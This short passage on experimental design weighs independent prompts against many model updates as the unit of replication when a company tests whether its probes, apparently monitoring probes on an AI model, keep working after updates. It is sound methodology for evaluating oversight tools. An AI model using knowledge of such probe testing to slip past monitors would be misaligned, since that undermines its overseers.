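The unit of replication also depends on what the company wants to know. If it will use only this one updated model, it needs to know how often the probe fails on that model, so independent prompts are the right unit. To claim that its probes keep working after updates in general, it has to test them on many updates.
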